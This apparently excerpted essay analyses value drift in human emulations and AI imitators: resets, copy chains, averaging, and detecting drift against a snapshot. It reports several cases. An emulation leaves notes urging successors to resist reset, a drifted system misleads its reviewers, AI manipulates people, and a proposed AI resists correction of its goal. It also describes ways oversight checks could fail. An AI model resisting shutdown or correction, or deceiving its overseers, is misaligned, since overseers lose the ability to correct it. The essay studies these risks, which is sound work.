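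One of Wei Dai's three objections was that corrupting text may be easy to make. The participant had accepted that a very powerful reasoner could write a page that would corrupt someone in an hour, but assumed that no such reasoner would be around. Dai thought that a model of the person and some fairly crude search techniques might be enough to produce such a page. Resets make this worse in one respect, because an attacker who obtained the snapshot could try thousands of pages on it in private. A page that worked once would probably work on every new instance, since none would remember the last attack. Dai concluded that the operator would need a larger technological lead over everyone else than the participant had in mind, and that nobody knows how large.

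Dai's next objection applies even without an attacker. Short-lived copies can do work that would take one person years only if they can pass information to each other. One copy might write down a mistaken and harmful philosophical insight in good faith and convince its successors, and the second step of the argument would then fail. Leake's readers worried about the same thing. Leake had no solution to ideas that spread from copy to copy, but thought them unlikely enough for the plan to remain promising.

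Human reviewers could catch some of these insights, but they would slow the work down. At half an hour for each week's notes, one person would need about 2,600 hours, or 65 working weeks, to check a century's worth. The chain would finish that century in 36.5 days at a thousand times human speed. A team of reviewers could keep up, but the notes might corrupt them.

The remaining objection is that the system affects its own later inputs. People will read its answers, act on them and come back with new questions, which will no longer be the ordinary text that the argument started from. Someone could ask a series of innocent-looking questions whose answers helped them write a corrupting page. To prevent this, the operator would have to stop information from flowing from one answer into a later question, or show that the part of society the information passes through also preserves people's values.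 The participant thought this was the biggest problem for the structure of the argument and had no good reply.

Dai doubted that anyone could reason rigorously about such a system without first understanding what makes a philosophical argument correct. With that knowledge, designers might give the copies instructions for handling arguments safely. But ordinary language is imprecise and people have unknown weaknesses, so Dai found it hard to see how anyone could be confident in such instructions.

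The operator can lower the risk by limiting how much each copy passes on. Hanson describes a "safe" that holds two spur copies and lets out only one bit, a yes or no. One emulation can use it to show another that "you'd agree with me if I could tell you what I know." A single bit can mislead, but it can't carry a seductive argument, or useful knowledge such as how to design a bridge. HCH lets copies pass on more than the safe does but less than Leake's gigabyte, because they exchange only questions and answers. A bad idea in one branch can reach the others only through the copies above it.

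Even HCH could be corrupted by an answer that persuades anyone who reads it to return the same answer. If the tree of copies has no bottom, every copy could give that answer because the copy below gave it, and this would be one solution consistent with HCH's definition. Ruling this out would require showing that the questions get smaller at every step until a copy can answer without help.

### Averaging over many copies

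Instead of relying on one copy at each step, the operator could ask many and combine their answers. Suppose *n* copies each estimate how much weight to give the interests of animals. Each estimate differs from the one the original person would endorse by a shared bias *B*, plus an independent random error with standard deviation *σ*. The variance of the sum of *n* such errors is *nσ*². Averaging divides the sum by *n* and its variance by *n*², which leaves *σ*²/*n*. The average is therefore off by

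*B* ± *σ*/√*n*

If *B* is 0.5 and *σ* is 1, a single copy is off by 0.5 ± 1. The average of a hundred copies is off by 0.5 ± 0.1, and the average of ten thousand by 0.5 ± 0.01. Adding copies shrinks the random error but not the bias, so the operator becomes more confident in an answer that is still off by about 0.5.

Dai made this point about mistaken insights. If a bad idea takes hold by chance, running the copies with different random influences can filter it out. This won't work if the person is naturally inclined towards a bad line of argument, or becomes inclined towards it in the strange setting of a chain of one-hour lives. Copies that share blind spots can reach false convergence, as can happen in long reflection.

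Philosophical arguments can't be averaged like numbers, so the copies might have to vote on which notes to keep. Voting would suppress errors that most copies avoid, but it would make errors that most of them commit nearly certain. Suppose 101 copies each read a tempting but mistaken argument. If each has a 40% chance of accepting it, a majority will accept it only about 2% of the time, but if each has a 60% chance, that rises to about 98%.

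Leake proposed a filter of this kind for accidents. Readers had pointed out that, somewhere in a chain millions of days long, the user would get hit by a truck before answering, or drop a coffee cup on the keyboard and send nonsense. Leake suggested putting a thousand slight variations of each question to a thousand copies and discarding missing or garbled answers. That should work well for accidents like these, which happen at random. It would help much less against a dangerous AI that someone else built during the simulated day, because, as Leake conceded, such an AI could probably take over the copies that were supposed to check each other.

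### What no one can learn in a week

Some skills take years of practice, and reading notes can't replace it. A copy of a lawyer that lasts a week can read a predecessor's advice on surgery but can't become a surgeon in that time. Hanson considers lost chances to learn the main drawback of using spurs. In a blog post, *Shulman On Superorgs*, he argues that relying on brief copies of one central mind could greatly reduce innovation.

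Eliezer Yudkowsky raised a similar objection to Christiano's one-day copies. He asked how any number of copies, each able to learn algebra by the end of its day, could invent Hessian-free optimization, an advanced method for training neural networks that nobody can explain well to a person without calculus. The copies might do it by following a huge set of instructions that none of them understood, as a clerk could write Chinese sentences by following rules without knowing the language. Their good character would then protect no one, because a copy that doesn't know what the whole system is doing can't tell whether to object.

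Christiano accepted that well-meaning copies can jointly carry out a harmful search for solutions, and that the scheme works only if they can become more capable without such a search. He thought the underlying dispute was about how finely people can divide intellectual work, and proposed settling it with experiments on simple tasks.

Ought, a research organization, tried something like this with living people. In its relay experiments, each participant spent ten minutes on a mathematical problem, then left notes for the next person to continue from. Some later participants spent their turns tidying the notes and setting out clear next steps instead of working on the problem. Some problems still seemed out of reach for people with ten-minute "lifespans". One reader compared the set-up to a story in which alchemists spend years catching up on earlier work before they can add to it, and rely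 on specialist editors to shorten that period.

Ten minutes is about 1/670 of the waking hours in a week, so these experiments provide little evidence about week-long lives. The work also passed between different people, whereas a copy would read notes by someone who thinks exactly as it does. That should make the notes easier to follow but mistakes harder to notice. The experiments also tested whether people could solve problems, not whether their values changed.

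Researchers could estimate *c* with today's learned imitators. They would give one instance a persuasive moral essay, have it write notes for a fresh instance that hadn't seen the essay, and repeat the handover several hundred times. Asking every instance the same questions about values would show how much of the essay's effect survived each handover. The result would apply to that model and kind of note, and might not carry over to emulations.

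The simplest way to avoid losing skills at each reset is to update the snapshot. An operator could train one instance as a surgeon for five years, test it thoroughly, save it, and start every later week of surgery from that snapshot. In the random-walk model, the five years of training add a spread of about 0.45 standard deviations, and they add it only once. If the operator needs ten professions and trains a separate copy of the original snapshot for each, every copy has that same spread after training, whereas a single mind that learned all ten in turn would have a spread of 1.4.

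Separate training also has a drawback. In the same post, Hanson argues that once copies have adapted to different jobs, it may be hard to merge them into a single mind with all their skills. The copy that is best on average may be much worse at each job than that job's specialist. Hanson also doubts that a mind keeps its values in a small part that an operator could copy separately. If he is right, the operator can't copy five years of surgical skill from a trained instance without also copying any changes those years made to its values.

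### Whether the copies mind ending

Shulman acknowledges that resets would delete enormous numbers of short-lived emulations, and that emulations concerned with their own survival would rather escape. How they view deletion depends largely on what they believe about personal identity. Shulman cites a survey that asked philosophers about a machine that destroys a person's body and builds an exact copy elsewhere. More than a third thought or leaned towards thinking that the person survives, and slightly fewer that the person dies. But an exact copy keeps all of the person's memories, whereas an instance deleted at the end of its week has to accept that a sibling without its memories of that week will carry on.

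Hanson expects emulations to regard the end of a spur as something they choose not to remember rather than as a death. In *Shulman On Superorgs*, Hanson says that copies could agree to the terms of their lives before they exist, including when those lives will end. A snapshot can't know how it will feel at the end of its week, but an operator could at least choose someone who finds the arrangement acceptable and check how the first few copies react. Spurs can also retire, and Hanson thinks that running a retired emulation very slowly would cost little. One of Leake's readers suggested saving the simulated people to disk so that they could live later. Leake agreed, but added that, as the user, Leake would accept the copies' deaths for a better chance of saving the world.

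An instance that doesn't want to end is also a safety problem. It has a reason to leave notes urging its successor to resist the next reset, and the successor, starting from the same snapshot, is likely to find the same reasons convincing. Choosing a volunteer who is untroubled by the arrangement would lower this risk, although that attitude may weaken in a copy partway through work it cares about.

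## When drift is dangerous and when preventing it is

Most value drift would hurt nobody. An emulation that comes to prefer chess to music, or stops caring about its reputation, may do its job as before. Drift becomes harmful when it changes what the emulation does and nobody stops or reverses the result in time.

### From changed values to harm

Suppose two emulations have gradually stopped caring about people who live at ordinary speed. One designs vaccines and sends each design to human reviewers. The other runs a country's hospitals, and its orders take effect immediately.

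If the reviewers read five designs a day and miss 1% of the harmful ones, then even if the researcher produced only harmful designs, about one would get through every 20 working days. Running the researcher faster wouldn't change this, because a design does nothing until someone approves it.

No such limit applies to the decision-maker. If it gives *r* harmful orders per subjective year, runs at *s* times human speed, and people take *d* years to notice and shut it down, the number of harmful orders is

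*r* × *s* × *d*.

If a mind runs at 1,000 times ordinary speed, one harmful order per subjective month adds up to about 33 orders during a one-day delay. At ordinary speed, there would most likely be none.

Institutions usually adapt slowly. *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025) argues that AI moves too fast for existing institutions alone to make it safe, and compares it with aviation. Commercial aviation now has about one fatal accident per 16 million flights, but its death rate per kilometre took 50 years to fall about a hundredfold. An emulation running at 1,000 times human speed would live through 50,000 subjective years in those 50 years.

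Running several copies of a mind can raise or lower the risk, depending on whether one copy could do great harm alone. Suppose each copy has a 1% chance of turning dangerous. If any one of 100 copies could do great harm alone, independent drift is riskier, because the chance that at least one turns dangerous is 63% if they drift independently but only 1% if they all change together. Copies that check each other should differ, since harm then requires all of them to turn dangerous. If three copies must all sign an order, the chance that all three are dangerous is one in a million if they drift independently, but one in a hundred if the same argument converts them all.

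The harm also depends on whether people can undo it. If they cut a hospital's budget, they can restore it the next year, but they can't bring back patients who died in the meantime. Carlsmith, in *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, points out that people get philosophical questions wrong all the time without disaster. He thinks such mistakes threaten the whole future only if they lead permanently down the wrong path.

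Carlsmith gives manipulation as an example of a mistake that could do this. Advanced AI systems will have to apply our idea of manipulation to situations we can't understand. This could weaken the safeguard on the vaccine researcher. If the researcher's idea of manipulation had drifted, it might mislead its reviewers while believing it was only explaining its work.

### Human safety problems

An image classifier that does well on ordinary photographs can still mislabel one that someone has altered slightly to fool it, or fail on kinds of pictures missing from its training data. Wei Dai argues that human values probably have both weaknesses, and calls the results "human safety problems". If Dai is right, someone who behaves well in ordinary life may not be safe in very unfamiliar situations.

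AI systems built to help people could cause such failures by accident. They could give people power faster than those people can mature morally, or offer entertainment far more addictive than today's video games. An AI trying to find out what someone most wants might in effect search for whatever that person is least able to resist. If asked for moral arguments, it might produce some that are wrong but extremely persuasive.

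Dai expects deliberate manipulation to be easier than defence against it. Manipulators can check whether their target has accepted the new values, so an AI could learn to manipulate people fairly easily. Training an AI to protect people is much harder, because nobody knows how to separate manipulation from useful discussion. People could cut off all outside contact, but that would badly damage their moral development.

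One researcher replied that people can reason explicitly and notice when a situation is strange. Explicit reasoning has worked far outside the conditions in which humans evolved, whereas image classifiers fail on pictures very similar to their training data. Dai answered that intuition and reasoning can check each other but sometimes err in the same direction, as when people reason towards what they want to believe. Dai thought this check might stop most manipulation by other humans, with cults and Nazism among the exceptions, but would probably fail against a much more capable manipulator.

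Another participant asked how someone's values could be wrong if those values are the standard for judging right and wrong. Dai replied that some values seem more arbitrary than others. A value you learned as a child seems less arbitrary than one caused by a cosmic ray hitting your brain, and a value that comes from a random reaction to an alien situation is more like the one caused by the cosmic ray. The test of endorsed change supports this distinction, because it lets the starting person reject a value for how it arose.

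Paul Christiano accepted that some inputs make people behave badly and that deliberating well is much harder than manipulating someone. He disagreed mildly about the problem's urgency and thought the remedies would differ from those for image classifiers. He suggested studying which pressures corrupt values, building AI that is better at helping people clarify what they want, and choosing safer defaults for technologies that could manipulate their users.

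Dai's comparison applies to a long-running emulation even if nobody tries to manipulate it. After a few centuries, most of what it deals with could be unlike anything that shaped its values. Explicit reasoning may also protect it less than it protects living people, who have critics and rivals. A commenter on *Decoupling deliberation from competition* suspects that competition is part of why people reason as well as they do, and that without it societies' reasoning can get worse or drift at random. Sheltering an emulation from harmful influences could also remove this pressure to reason well.

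### The cost of never changing

Protecting a goal from people whose values have been corrupted can also prevent people from correcting it. Dai once proposed an AI whose final goal would refer to what emulations would conclude after reflecting in a safe, familiar setting. The AI would learn from living people at first, but could stop relying on them later. Dai said it should resist any attempt by living people to change its final goal, because they might have become corrupted in ways it couldn't yet detect. That resistance would also stop them from fixing a mistake in the goal.

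The original values may well contain serious mistakes. Dale and Saad argue in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment* that, given humanity's moral record, aligning AI with human preferences could cause a catastrophe as easily as prevent one. They also discuss arguments that natural selection shaped some of our values in ways that give us reason to doubt them. If a mind's values couldn't change, any such mistake would keep affecting its decisions for as long as it ran.

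An operator could go further and forbid all reasoning that might lead to value drift, but this would halt progress in philosophy. One participant in an online discussion doubted that technology could keep advancing without that progress, because using a new technology safely often requires answering philosophical questions.

A simple model shows when it is worth preventing drift. Let *B* be the distance, in standard deviations, between an imitation's starting values and the values its original would endorse after good reflection. If the operator freezes the imitation's values, that error never shrinks. If the operator lets them change, suppose that a share *p* of the error survives each year of reflection, but that random drift adds yearly steps with standard deviation *σ*. The typical error then settles at

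*σ*/√(1 − *p*²).

If *p* is 0.98, the long-run error is about 1.0 for yearly steps of 0.2 and 0.25 for steps of 0.05. An imitation that starts with an error of 0.5 is therefore better frozen in the long run if the steps are 0.2, and better left to change if they are 0.05.

Nobody knows any of these numbers. The model also assumes that reflection moves a mind towards values its original would endorse, but the careers of philosophers and judges provide little evidence of that. If reflection has no such tendency, *p* is 1, the typical error keeps growing, and freezing the starting values eventually becomes the better choice, however bad they were.

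### How good the values need to be

Some AI safety researchers think human values are fragile, meaning that a very powerful system pursuing slightly wrong goals as hard as it could would create a world almost worthless to us. In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* (2025), Carlsmith grants this for goals about the long-term future. He adds that the usual theoretical arguments for fragility would also apply to slight differences between two people's values, or between one person's values at different times. If those arguments are sound, a person with unlimited power could ruin the future after a few decades of ordinary drift.

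Carlsmith concludes that people should not aim to build systems that need so much trust. Safety depends more on whether a system refuses to do certain things, such as seize power, than on what world it would most like to create. He compares refusing to seize power to identifying cats in new photographs, which a program can do even if its concept of a cat doesn't exactly match ours. Producing the most catlike image possible would probably require a closer match. Similarly, two honest people may disagree about bizarre cases and still both tell the truth in practice.

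If this is right, an operator could tolerate a lot of drift in an emulation's tastes and moral theories as long as it kept refusing to do harmful things. But Carlsmith describes two ways these refusals could fail. A mind that badly wants some outcome may find a harmful way to get it that its scruples don't cover, or it may want the outcome enough to override them. An emulation could therefore become dangerous if its ambitions grew while its scruples stayed the same. Carlsmith also wants people to limit what such systems can do, and thinks it extremely dangerous to rely on refusals alone in systems that are smarter than humans and have strange motives.

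He is writing about AI systems trained to follow instructions and to accept shutdown or changes to their values. A human emulation would start with human motives, and as Carlsmith notes, people generally resist death and brainwashing. An emulation might therefore be harder to correct than these AI systems.

*Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* gives a more general reason for hope. If humans can bring about a good future, sufficiently human-like minds with good social motives probably can too. But humans have so far had short lives and limited power, and an emulation that ran a country for centuries would have neither limit.

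### Comparing a mind with its younger self

The simplest way to detect drift is to repeat a value test every subjective year, which at 1,000 times human speed means about every nine hours. The test should cover goals and particular decisions, since a convert's personality scores may hardly change. Even then, the imitation might remember which answers satisfied the operator before and repeat them. If each test has a 1% chance of a false alarm, the operator should expect about five false alarms in 500 subjective years. Resetting the imitation after each one would end its life about once a century even if its values never changed.

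The snapshot provides a better baseline. The operator can start 100 new instances from it, ask them and the old instance the same question, and see whether the old one's answer is unusual. This works even for questions that nobody had thought of when the snapshot was taken. Suppose 97 new instances refuse to deceive the operator about a shortage of medicine, but the old one is willing to. It may have drifted, or it may know something they don't. The operator can give the new instances the relevant facts. If they change their minds, the old instance has probably learned something rather than drifted.

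Sometimes a list of facts won't explain the difference, because the old instance reached its conclusion through decades of argument. The operator could then let a fresh copy question the old instance and decide whether to endorse the change. The fresh copy is well suited to this because it still has the original's values and knows how the original tends to deceive itself.

However, a fresh copy may reject a true conclusion because it can't follow the reasoning, or accept a false one because it can't find the flaw. A fresh copy of the London merchant of 1800 might dismiss a sound argument for abolishing slavery. It might also accept a bad argument from an older self that had come to despise ordinary people. The older self would be unusually good at manipulating the copy, because it would remember which arguments had worked on it.

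Giving the fresh copy more time may not help. To use invented numbers, suppose one in ten of the old instance's new moral conclusions is an improvement and the rest are errors. After an hour, the fresh copy accepts 30% of the improvements and 10% of the errors, so 25% of the conclusions it accepts are improvements. After a year, it accepts 80% of the improvements but also 40% of the errors, so only 18% of the conclusions it accepts are improvements. To follow an argument that took decades to develop, the copy may have to go through much of what changed the old instance, which would make it a less independent judge.

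Dai worries that well-meaning AI might corrupt human values. A commenter replied that if we can never identify the situations in which our values fail, the problem is hopeless, and if we can, an AI that modelled us accurately could identify them too. But people often recognize a mistake only after leaving the group that encouraged it. A copy of a person made before they joined the group may notice corruption more easily, but it also lacks any later experience that a real insight depends on.

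A fresh copy's objection is therefore a better guide than its approval. The operator could let an objection block any irreversible plan, but ask for more evidence before acting on an approval. However, blocking a good plan can also do lasting harm. If the merchant's fresh copy could have vetoed abolition, people would have remained enslaved for as long as it objected. Using judges copied from several different people would reduce the risk of a shared weakness, though perhaps none of them could follow the argument.

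### Frozen, reset and free-running imitations

An operator can freeze an imitation's values but let it keep its memories, reset it regularly to its snapshot, or leave it running freely.

| | Frozen | Reset | Free-running |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corruption | Changes that the tests miss | Little in one life, but notes can pass it on | Risk grows with age |
| Missed correction | High, because the operator undoes moral insights too | High, unless the operator updates the snapshot | Lowest, if reflection improves values |
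| Lost ability | Skills that the operator can't separate from changed values | Anything that takes longer than one life to learn | Lowest, unless the mind becomes rigid |
| Safer choice for | Long jobs under agreed rules | Short tasks that others can check | Open questions, as an adviser only |

Resets are the safer choice for designing bridges or checking software, because operators can divide this work into short tasks, other people can test the results, and few decisions depend on unsettled moral questions. Long chains of short lives need more caution. Dai warned that imitating only people's short-term behaviour discards internal changes that might affect where their thinking ends up, so good results over a few days may not predict what happens later.

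In reply to a related worry, Christiano said he trusts his future self's reasoning, even though that self will use toasters and textbooks he doesn't fully understand. Dai answered that people have long experience with toasters and textbooks, and that an opposing AI might exploit subtle errors that no human would find. Dai's point matters most when a chain of copies has powerful opponents, and much less when the copies are designing a bridge that engineers will inspect.

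Freezing an imitation's values suits jobs that need years of continuous memory and rules that other people have agreed on, such as managing a pension fund. The members want the manager to keep the promises it made at the start, and a legislature can change the rules if they prove unjust. If nobody outside can change the rules, freezing a powerful imitation risks value lock-in.

A free-running imitation makes the most sense for moral philosophy, where the point is to find out whether to change one's mind. It is safest if it controls nothing and publishes no faster than people can read and criticize its work. Persuasive errors could still spread, but people would have time to answer them.

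None of these arrangements would make the hospital decision-maker safe if nobody could stop or reverse its orders. A free-running version might become cruel, and a frozen or reset version might keep a cruelty its original never recognized. The operator would do better to reduce the decision-maker's authority, for example by delaying major orders until people had reviewed them.

For AI more generally, Carlsmith suggests starting with work that doesn't require very human-like judgment, then using that work to prepare for questions that do, such as policy on settling space. He worries that the problem of manipulation can't be put off in this way, because the systems doing the early work may already be able to manipulate the people who rely on them.
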